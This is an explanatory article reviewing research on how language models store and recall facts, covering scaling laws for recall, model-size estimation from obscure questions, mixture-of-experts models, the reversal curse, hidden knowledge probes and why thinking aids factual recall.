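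This probably understates how much frequency matters for a single fact. More publications on a topic add new facts as well as repeating old ones, so a literature ten times larger doesn't repeat each paper's details ten times as often. Citation counts are a closer measure of how often one paper's details appear. Larger models recall less-cited papers. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

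The smallest models seem to have produced references mainly from patterns. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B cited an author called Smith in all 24 topics. Mid-sized models often named a real paper but got its year, journal or co-authors wrong.

The scores cover only references that the models generated themselves, which were facts they could produce easily, so their recall of a randomly chosen paper would be lower. References are also unusual facts because they have a fixed format and are repeated often in bibliographies. The direction of both effects should hold for other facts, but the coefficients may not.

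### Signal and noise

Smith and colleagues explain the curve with superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Because of this overlap, recalling one concept also picks up a little of many others. Two random directions in a space of N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000.

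On this account, a model recalls a fact if its signal exceeds the noise from the overlaps. The signal grows with the fact's frequency f, say as f^b, and the noise shrinks as 1/√N. The logarithm of their ratio is

log(signal / noise) = b log f + ½ log N

Frequency and size therefore add up on a logarithmic scale, as they do in the fitted formula.

Connecting this mechanism to the measured quantities requires assuming that the signal grows as a power of frequency, the number of usable dimensions as a power of the parameter count, and a fact's frequency as a power of the number of works on its topic. Smith and colleagues could not check these assumptions separately because only their combined effect is visible in the data. They chose the sigmoid to keep scores between 0 and 1, and the theory does not require it. The good fit therefore supports the formula more than the mechanism. Recall would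 also improve with model size and fact frequency if models filled their capacity with the most frequent facts first.

The formula implies that increasing model size alone is an inefficient way to improve recall of rare facts. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study with a known size (1.6 trillion parameters), scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. Their published coefficients give roughly 33 trillion, and both figures lie far outside the range of the data.

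### Obscure questions as a measure of size

Li tested whether a model's size can be inferred from its knowledge of obscure facts. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. The first tier includes the capital of Norway, the fifth includes the year Eliot, Maine, was founded (1810), and the seventh includes the country where Tadekho Hill is located (Canada). Li tried to exclude questions that a model could answer by reasoning instead of recall.

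Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, with an R² of 0.91:

score (%) = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

This gives about 38% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 54% for one with 70 billion. Recall within a single tier is more like the sigmoid of Smith and colleagues. It is nearly flat for models that are too small, then rises, then levels off. The average of seven such curves at different positions looks like a straight line.

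The way Li chose the questions helps to produce this line. Li sorted them into seven tiers using six reference models, ranging from Qwen 2.5 0.5B (half a billion parameters) to Kimi K2.5 (about a trillion) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of the first six tiers holds questions that its reference model answered correctly and the next weaker one did not. The seventh holds questions that all six missed. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a weaker model answered them and a stronger one missed them, on the grounds that such questions are usually ambiguous.

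Many of those questions were probably ambiguous. But the filter would also remove any real cases where a small model recalls a fact that a larger one doesn't, and those cases would be evidence against the claim that recall improves with model size.

Much of the slope also comes from the way the tiers were designed. If every model correctly answered all the questions in the tiers up to its own size and no others, the score would rise by four of the seven tiers, or 57 points, between Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Kimi K2.5, which is 2,000 times larger. That is about 17 points per tenfold increase in size, close to the 15.9 that Li measured. Li checked the result by predicting each model's size from a line fitted to the other models, but this check can't correct for how the questions were selected, because it uses the same questions.

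Most of the models, which come from 19 developers, fall near the same line, and the selection doesn't guarantee that. Li also left out some open models that declined unusually often or that post-training seemed to have damaged. In a related analysis of 100 open models, size alone gave an R² of 0.815. Tests that Li did not design provide better support. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, size gave an R² of 0.90, though for only ten open models. Together with the results of Smith and colleagues, this makes the link between size and recall secure, but the exact slope and straightness of Li's line depend partly on the test.

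The test is less useful for its original purpose of estimating the size of closed models. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, re-analysed the first version and flagged 9% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. They also found that Li's code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the description in Li's paper. Without that step, R² fell from 0.917 to 0.815. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism, stopped penalising wrong answers and removed 89 questions. Li's revised estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 trillion to 15 trillion.

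### No clear gain over time

Small models have improved greatly on reasoning tests. Li cites the Densing Law, an estimate that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If factual recall had kept pace, scores on Li's questions would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month at a fixed size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Sturb and LawrenceC tested the first version of this result in several ways, such as comparing models only within the same family, and it held each time.

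This rules out recall improving at anything near the pace of reasoning, but not a slower gain. A rise of 0.33 points a month is about 4 points a year, which on Li's scale equals the gain from making a model about 1.8 times as large. New models may also decline to answer more questions than old ones, which would hide some improvement. Still, a small model from 2026 is unlikely to recall many more obscure facts than one of the same size from 2023, even if it is far better at mathematics.

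### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

Parameter counts are harder to compare when a model doesn't use all its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router scores them for each token. Only the few highest-scoring experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. DeepSeek V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so its compute per token is closer to that of a much smaller dense model.

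In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters matter more for recall than active parameters do. Across 41 such models, Li found that total parameters predicted scores with an R² of 0.67, compared with 0.41 for active parameters. This makes sense if different experts store different facts, because a question can activate the expert that stores the relevant fact.

The gap between 0.67 and 0.41 exaggerates the difference between total and active parameters. As Sturb and LawrenceC point out, most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and this narrow range limits how much active parameters can explain. In Li's first version, size estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.69 when based on active parameters and 1.49 when based on total parameters.

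Controlled training gives stronger evidence. Allen-Zhu and Li trained mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts on their biography dataset. Although these models used 8.8% of their parameters for each token, dense models with the same total number of parameters stored only 1.3 times as much knowledge.

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained families of models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens. When the number of experts active for each token was fixed, adding experts steadily improved results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, adding experts helped only up to a point and then made results worse. Reasoning worked best with about 20 training tokens per parameter, while recall kept improving with more parameters for the same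 data. Neither reinforcement learning after pretraining nor more computation at answering time changed these trends.

Whether a mixture-of-experts model quite matches a dense model of the same total size is less clear. Li found that such models scored 2 to 4 points higher than dense ones, while Smith and colleagues found that they did worse. The kind of fact seems to matter. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, which has 5.1 billion active parameters, and the dense Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, both scored about 56% on Li's questions. On scholarly references, they scored 0.14 and 0.36. (Li's table also lists GPT-OSS as dense, which slightly blurs the comparison between the two types.)

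### Models of the same size

Model families also differ in recall at the same size. In the study by Smith and colleagues, Llama models did better than expected for their size, while Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models did worse. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32, while Gemma 3 27B, which is more than three times as large, scored 0.22. Smith and colleagues attribute these differences to training data and procedure, which is consistent with the large effect of junk text in the biography experiments. But developers rarely publish enough about their data for anyone to check this explanation.

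These differences don't always carry over from one kind of fact to another. Llama 3.1 70B scored higher than Llama 3.3 70B on references (0.61 against 0.45) but lower on Li's questions (52% against 57%). Hermes, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B, scored 0.70 on references, against 0.64 for the original. But in Li's test, two Hermes models of that size scored like models with 22 and 58 billion parameters. The prompts may explain part of this. Smith and colleagues told models to give only the list of references, while Li, in questions about researchers, invited them to say if they did not know the person.

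### When a model declines to answer

Post-training that teaches a model to decline questions (abstention) can make its recall look worse than it is. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73% on Li's questions, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51%. In the fifth tier, the older model declined 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so the newer model could be smaller or hold fewer facts. But the jump in abstention makes it likely that post-training caused much of the drop in score.

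Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 56% without thinking and 71% with it, gives more direct evidence. Thinking doesn't change the weights, so they probably already contained at least some of the answers the model missed without thinking.

How a model that declines to answer compares with one that guesses depends on the scoring rule. Suppose two models can each recall 60 answers out of 100. One guesses the other 40 and gets 4 right, while the other declines all 40. If wrong answers score zero, the model that guesses scores 64 and the other scores 60. If each wrong answer loses a point, the model that guesses scores 28 and the other still scores 60. Li's estimates of model size show the same effect. When the penalty for a wrong answer rises from zero to two points, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, which often declines, rises from 538 billion parameters to 1.5 trillion. The estimate for GPT-4.1,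 which almost always answers, falls from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion.

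## Is a wrong answer a missing fact or one the model cannot reach?

A model can give a wrong answer because the fact is missing from its weights, or because the question doesn't bring out a fact stored there. A larger model or more training data can supply missing facts, while better post-training or more thinking might be enough to make stored facts usable.

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark, WikiProfile, to distinguish facts a model is missing from facts it has encoded but cannot reach. They call the first "empty shelves" and the second "lost keys", and they conclude that the strongest models' errors are mostly lost keys. Their evidence is good for well-documented facts, but their way of counting exaggerates the gap between encoding and recall.

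### Ten questions about each fact

WikiProfile contains 2,150 facts from the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles. One of them is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Each fact comes with ten questions:

- Two priming tasks give the model the article's text up to the answer, typically about 100 words. In one, the model continues the text after "along with bassist". In the other, it answers a question added to the end of the text.
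- Four closed-book questions give no such text. Two are direct questions, which ask for the bassist, and two are reverse questions, which ask for the band. Each comes in a wording close to the article's and in an everyday wording.
- Four multiple-choice questions repeat the closed-book ones with four options each.

The researchers tested 13 models with and without thinking and drew eight answers to each question, about 4.5 million in all. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them, and a second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with 98.2% of its labels in a sample. The grade for a question q is

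g(q) = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

This leaves out refusals and answers too vague to judge. A model passes a question if g(q) is above 0.5. It encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two priming tasks without thinking, and it knows a fact if it passes all four closed-book questions. The two definitions together give five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for four of the models.

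| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
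| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of the facts despite encoding them. With thinking, these shares fell to 11% and 12%. The drop slightly overstates the benefit of thinking, because a fact that a model knew without thinking still counts as known if the model got it wrong with thinking. Without thinking, the older GPT-4.1 recalled 66% of the facts, more than GPT-5, and it fell behind only when both models could think.

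In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model failed to encode fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The larger model was also much better at recalling the facts it had encoded, with direct recall rising from about 6% of them to 47%. Calderon and colleagues conclude from a rise in recall failures over the same range that scaling improves encoding more than recall, but the smaller model had encoded fewer facts that it could fail to recall.

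In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they encoded but could not recall directly, and less than 20% of the facts they did not encode. It also made their right answers more consistent across the eight samples. The Gemma models were not trained to think and were only prompted to think step by step. In the three larger ones, the prompt made it more likely that at least one sample was right, but less likely that nearly all were.

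### Rare facts and reverse questions

Calderon and colleagues ranked Wikipedia pages by page views and compared facts from the most popular fifth with facts from the least popular fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Thinking raised these recall rates to about 96% and 83%. Earlier work mostly attributed errors on rare facts to models not having stored them, but these results suggest that large models have stored many of these facts and have trouble recalling them.

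Reverse questions were also harder for 12 of the 13 models. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. With thinking, this gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

A model that learns a fact in one order can fail to recall it in the other, a weakness researchers call the reversal curse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, demonstrated it by fine-tuning GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". Each fact appeared in many wordings, but always in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time. When the name came first, it could give the description from the name 50% of the time. In the opposite direction, accuracy was 0.1% or less in both cases, and the model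 gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Adding more data didn't help, nor did adding examples of other facts stated in both orders.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It succeeded 79% of the time, and named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother. When they gave it the parents it had named and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success, and it did not name Cruise as Pfeiffer's son. This result is less conclusive than the fine-tuning one because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurs in GPT-4's training data. But GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact stated in the prompt, so the problem lies in using facts from the weights, not in the logic.

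### What multiple choice shows about reversal

The difficulty with reverse questions disappears when models pick the answer from a list. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse multiple-choice questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues therefore describe the reversal curse as a recall problem, in which models can recognise the right answer but cannot produce it.

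The multiple-choice result shows that the fact is in the weights, but not that the weights hold a link from the object back to the subject, because the options allow a model to work in the original direction. For example, if the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, and the options are Oasis, Blur, Pulp and Suede, a model can recall where each band first played and choose the one that fits.

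Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found evidence that models can store a fact but fail to recall it. They fine-tuned six chat models on descriptions of invented celebrities. When the name came before the description in the training text, Llama 3 8B could produce the name from the description only 2.7% of the time, but it picked the right name from four options 78.3% of the time. When the description came first, the pattern reversed. The model produced the right name 86.1% of the time but picked it from four options only 31.4% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from chance.

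Models try to recall facts by starting from the options, which explains both results. When Lin and colleagues asked four models to write down a relevant fact before choosing an answer, the models nearly always began with a name from the question or the options. Starting from a name works if the model has learned in training to go from names to descriptions, but fails if it has learned only to go from descriptions to names.

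Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined training methods that reduce the reversal curse by hiding words in a sentence and training the model to fill them in from the words on both sides. In tests on invented celebrities, two such methods raised reverse accuracy from near zero to 86.4% and 45%. Reverse accuracy was zero when the researchers never hid the entity that came first in the sentence, so the models had to be trained on the reverse prediction itself.

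Even in the two models that succeeded, the internal activity for a fact was far from that for its reverse. In one of them, a simple classifier given the difference in activity between two facts could not tell whether they were reverses of each other or unrelated. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models had probably stored the fact and its reverse separately. Their tests used small models and could detect only linear relations, so the two may still be linked in a more complicated way.

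When a model fails a reverse question, the failure can therefore be one of both recall and storage. The model has stored the fact, but possibly only in a form that starts from the subject. It could get around this by thinking of candidate answers and checking each one before it responds, even if its weights don't store the fact in reverse.

### Any of two and all of four

The gap between encoding and recall in WikiProfile also depends on how Calderon and colleagues count. A model needs to pass only one of two priming tasks to encode a fact, but it must pass all four closed-book questions to know it. Imagine a model that passes every question with a probability of 90%, independently of the others:

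- It encodes a fact with probability 1 − 0.1² = 99%.
- It knows a fact with probability 0.9⁴ = 66%.

The closed-book questions are exactly as easy for this model as the priming tasks, yet it seems unable to recall a third of its facts. Its results look similar to those of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. Results on real questions about the same fact are correlated, since a model that passes one is more likely to pass another, and this makes the effect smaller. If the correlation were perfect, both rates would be 90%.

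The same arithmetic affects the comparison between popular and rare facts. Suppose a model passes each question with a probability of 95% for popular facts and 85% for rare ones. It would then encode 99.8% of the popular facts and 97.8% of the rare ones, a gap of 2 points, but know 81% and 52% of them, a gap of 29 points. A small gap in encoding with a large gap in recall is therefore weak evidence that rare facts are specifically hard to recall.

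Success rates for each of the ten questions would show how much of the gap comes from counting. Calderon and colleagues do not report them, but their figures for GPT-5 allow a partial check. Of the facts it encoded, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9%, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65% (61.6 / 95.3). It follows that it passed both questions in at least one direction for about 92% of them:

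82.9 + 74 − 64.6 ≈ 92

This is strong evidence for half of the claim, that GPT-5 has stored nearly all these facts, because it could state them without the article's text. It weakens the other half, because most of what the benchmark counts as a failure of direct recall is a failure in one direction only. In Calderon and colleagues' own breakdown, larger models most often fail only the reverse questions.

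When a user asks one direct question about a fact GPT-5 encodes, the failure rate is between about 9% and 17%, much lower than a third. GPT-5 failed at least one of the two direct wordings for 17.1% of the facts it encoded. The average rate for a single wording would be 17.1% if it always failed both together, and half that if it never did. The same reasoning gives 13% to 26% for reverse questions.

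Calderon and colleagues ran two checks that do not resolve this problem. First, they raised the pass mark from 0.5 to as much as 0.99, and the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts. A few lucky samples are therefore unlikely to explain the encoding rates, but passing one of the two priming tasks is still enough. Second, they found no significant difference between the two wordings in any of 104 tests. Those tests compared average success rates, which can match even if a model fails on different facts in each wording. If a model fails on a different 10% of the facts in each wording, it passes both for only 80%.

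The comparison between direct and reverse questions is more reliable because it applies the same rule to both. The result also held when the researchers included facts that the models did not encode, and when they compared answers of the same type, such as people or places.

### Could the models be guessing from the text?

The priming tasks could overstate encoding in another way, because 100 words about a subject can give away the answer. Calderon and colleagues used a language model to filter out facts that were easy to guess. In one example from the model's instructions, South Africa was a bad choice of answer because the text was about an airline and had already placed it in Johannesburg.

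Some of the examples that the instructions recommend look fairly easy to guess, though. One text describes an American country singer and breaks off just before naming the chart on which sixteen of the singer's singles appeared, Hot Country Songs. Another describes a refurbished stadium in Athens that hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of the first modern Olympics. A model could complete either text from general knowledge, without having stored anything about the singer or the stadium.

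Gemma 3 1B passed a priming task for only 14% of the facts, which suggests that the text does not give away most of the answers. But larger models can guess better from the same text because they have learned more. A stronger control would run the priming tasks on facts that cannot be in a model's training data, such as invented ones or events after its training ended. The share it got right would show how much of the encoding rate comes from guessing.

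Carlini and colleagues found that long passages also help a model reproduce text it has memorised. The priming tasks are therefore sensitive tests of encoding, but they can also detect facts that a model has stored in a form it can hardly use elsewhere. How easily a model can reach a fact depends on how much context it needs.

### Supplying the first token

A much smaller hint can also produce the right answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, started the model's answer with the first token of the correct one and let the model continue. If a tokeniser splits "Boardwalk" in two, for example, the model receives "Board" and must supply the rest. Their main results cover only answers of at least two tokens, because otherwise the hint would be the whole answer.

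In 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on three sets of English questions. In all but the three weakest models, the share was 40% to 50%, and it did not fall as models got larger. Starting with a random token instead lowered accuracy.

The hint carries information, so a corrected error does not prove that the model had encoded the fact. For example, "Board" rules out the Haçienda, which would help a model that was only guessing among Manchester clubs. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct first tokens with wrong ones that suited the same type of answer and to which the model gave equal probability. The models continued the correct ones more confidently. Most of the errors that the hint corrected were also ones the models could correct by reasoning without it.

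These results, from different questions and different models, support the view that recall failures are common. Such failures are also hard to fix. When models tried different first characters without being given the correct answer, accuracy improved little because they usually still selected their own wrong start.

### Facts that a model never states

Researchers can also look for a fact in a model's internal activity. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method ranks possible answers:

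K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

An external method uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of producing an answer or of judging it true. An internal method can also use the activity inside the network. The internal method here was a probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal method gives a clearly higher K than every external one.

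One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. Pairing each of the two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of four wrong ones gave eight pairs. Ranking answers by the model's probability of producing them put the right answer first in three pairs, compared with five for the model's own judgements of truth and all eight for the probe.

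Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe's K was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best external method's. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

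These cases explain only a minority of the errors. The models produced no right answer in 1,000 attempts for 56% of the questions, and the probe found a hidden answer for about one in six of these. Even when the researchers added the correct answer to the list of candidates, the probe put it first for only 32% of all questions, compared with 21% that the models ordinarily answered correctly. A better probe might find more, and Gekhman and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For models of this size, though, the results fit those of the smaller Gemma 3 models on WikiProfile, which had many missing facts as well as unreachable ones.

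### Facts that really are missing

Very obscure facts seem to be missing even from the largest models. In the most obscure tier of Li's questions, the strongest models got only about 22% to 28% right, partly by guessing. These scores are low partly because of how Li selected the questions, but thinking also did not help in this tier. If the models had encoded many of these facts, thinking should have recovered some of them, as it did in WikiProfile.

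The two sets of results are compatible because WikiProfile contains few facts this obscure. Its facts come from the openings of Wikipedia articles. Developers are likely to train on these articles, and other websites often copy them. Even the "rare" facts, which come from the least-viewed fifth of the sampled pages, are prominent enough to appear in an article's summary. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their facts are relatively prominent and that the results may not hold for other sources. An encoding rate of 95% to 98% is therefore weak evidence that a model has encoded a town's founding date that appears in one local history, or facts about a researcher whose papers have a few dozen citations.

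## Why does reasoning help with facts that need no working out?

Thinking before answering helps models recall facts such as the year of an award, even though these facts have no intermediate results to write down and build on, as a mathematics problem does. It helps thinking models recall about half of the WikiProfile facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly.

To find the reason, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models in *Thinking to Recall* that can answer with thinking on or off, using the same weights: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. They used the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions about manufacturers, record labels, authors and spouses.

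### A hundred attempts at each question

Their main measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If c of n samples are right, the estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, if 3 of 100 samples are right, pass@1 is 3%, pass@10 is 27% and pass@100 is 100%.

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. The researchers used larger values of k to test whether thinking produces answers that the model would otherwise almost never reach. If thinking only made fairly likely answers more likely, the model without thinking would catch up as k grew. Instead, the gap persisted up to 100 attempts and often widened. For Qwen on SimpleQA Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k.

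A weakness of pass@k is that it rewards varied guesses, since a hundred different guesses at a year will often include the right one. Varied guessing can't explain the whole effect, because thinking also raised pass@1. But the result for Qwen is less secure than the others, because its sampling settings differed between modes. Following the developer's recommendations, the researchers had it sample from the most likely tokens that make up 95% of the probability with thinking on, but only 80% with thinking off. The lower limit excludes rare answers, which are the ones that matter at large k. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same settings in both modes.

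Thinking might also help by breaking a question into steps. SimpleQA Verified labels some questions as needing several steps or some reasoning, and thinking helped no more on these than on simple ones. There were few of them, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. But 903 of the 1,000 questions need only one fact, so most of the gain must have another cause.

### Computation without content

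A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do before producing a token. Each token of thinking adds another pass through the layers, and attention makes the results available to later tokens. The model could use these extra passes as a computational buffer, regardless of the text's content.

Gekhman and colleagues tested this by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with the repeated phrase on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

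The researchers tested whether the model simply works better in thinking mode, perhaps because it saw more training examples in that mode. With thinking mode on but only one copy of "Let me think," the model did worse than with the full-length filler, so the amount of text matters too. On SimpleQA Verified, results improved with more filler up to 2,048 tokens and then declined steadily. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall when models receive meaningless filler before other tasks, such as solving systems of equations.

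One question was when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without thinking, the model answered 2019. With thinking, it restated the question, planned a web search it could not run, and correctly answered 2018. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but not with the single copy. The two years are adjacent, so this case alone could be luck.

Real thinking gave 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly smaller sets of questions. Content-free text in thinking mode therefore accounts for most of the gain on a single attempt. It did less well over many attempts, where the researchers attribute most of the gain to the content of the thinking.

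### Related facts as a bridge

The thinking tended to list candidate answers, describe a search or state facts about the topic, and rarely contained a chain of deductions. In people, thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to recall, which psychologists call priming. The researchers proposed that models do something similar and called it factual priming.

They tested it as follows:

1. A language model extracted the facts stated in the thinking.
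2. It removed facts already given in the question.
3. It removed statements that gave away the right answer, or the answer the model had settled on.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the question again with thinking off and the remaining facts in the prompt.

Supplying the facts recovered most of the gain in pass@k. Repeating "There is no factual information in the context" to the same length recovered much less. Replacing the thinking with the facts, while keeping thinking mode on, worked even better, and on EntityQuestions it matched full thinking with far less text. The facts came from the model itself, so they added no outside information.

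When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking turned off, the model answered Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. It still answered Birendra when given only the facts about the earlier kings. However, such a list not only helps the model recall related names but also shows where to continue and which names to rule out.

Some hints may also have remained, since the filter kept facts that mentioned the answer without linking it to the question. When the researchers removed every mention of the answer, the gain shrank but was still well above the gain from filler. So the recalled facts help, though the experiment can't show whether they do so through priming or by narrowing down the candidates.

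### False facts along the way

A model can also state false facts while thinking. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 runs of thinking per question and had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each stated fact separately with web search. They called a run clean if all its facts were correct, and hallucinated if at least one was false.

| Question set | Right answers after clean runs | Right answers after hallucinated runs |
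| --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

The checker's verdicts matched a manual check of 20 facts, which is a small sample. The checker had to count a fact as false if it found no evidence, so a true but obscure fact could make a run count as hallucinated. Obscure topics also have harder questions.

Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, even if neither causes the other. To control for this, the researchers compared clean and hallucinated runs of the same question, using only questions with at least ten of each. They plotted accuracy on the hallucinated runs against accuracy on the clean runs and fitted a line. The slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, and they took a slope below 1 as evidence that false facts lower accuracy.

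But random error in the clean accuracy also flattens the line. If false facts had no effect and the questions' true accuracies were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected slope would be (1/12) / (1/12 + 1/60), or about 0.83, with ten clean runs per question, and 0.96 with 50. Many questions probably had more than ten clean runs, so random error may explain only part of the result, but the slope is still weak evidence.

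The researchers' simulation of choosing among runs is more informative, because it compares runs of the same question and averages over questions.

| Runs used | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only those whose facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Among runs that state facts, excluding those with false facts raised accuracy by only 1.1 and 1.4 points. If half of the runs for each question were free of false facts, those runs would be more accurate than the others by an average of 2 to 3 points, compared with 15 and 39 points when all questions are pooled. Most of the pooled gap therefore seems to come from hard questions, which lead to both false facts and wrong answers.

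Even the remaining difference may not show that false facts cause wrong answers. A model that leans towards a wrong answer in one run may invent facts to support it. Inserting false facts into otherwise accurate reasoning would test this directly. Choosing runs by their facts works whether or not the link is causal, but it needs a search tool to check the facts, and a user with a search tool could look up the answer. The method is more promising as a way to reward correct intermediate facts in training.

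### Training a model to recall

Developers have mostly used mathematics and code problems to train models to reason. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found signs that this training leaves room for improvement in recalling facts. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised factual recall by an average of 0.8 points across four reasoning models, but lowered mathematics scores in three of them.

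They then trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B by reinforcement learning on TriviaQA. For each question, the model generated eight attempts with thinking. Only the answer was scored, with 1 point for an exact answer and 0.5 for a longer one that contained the right answer. Training made the model more likely to produce the attempts that scored above the average of the eight.

| Test set | Before | Fine-tuned on its own correct attempts | Reinforcement learning |
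| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 71.5% | 72.5% | 74.5% |

The gain on SimpleQA is too small to distinguish from chance. Exact-match scores rose much more, from 36.5% to 63.6% on TriviaQA, but much of that increase comes from the model learning to give short answers. For every dataset in the table except StrategyQA, another model extracted the answer from the response before scoring.

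Training did not noticeably improve the model's reasoning. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, for example, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and settled on an "Abdul Hamid". The trained model wrote only "Answer: Rudyard Kipling."

Reinforcement learning can improve recall even when a model answers without reasoning first. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used it to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer directly, and removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training questions. Llama 3.1 8B's score on Natural Questions rose from 30% to 46%. None of the three models improved meaningfully on SimpleQA.

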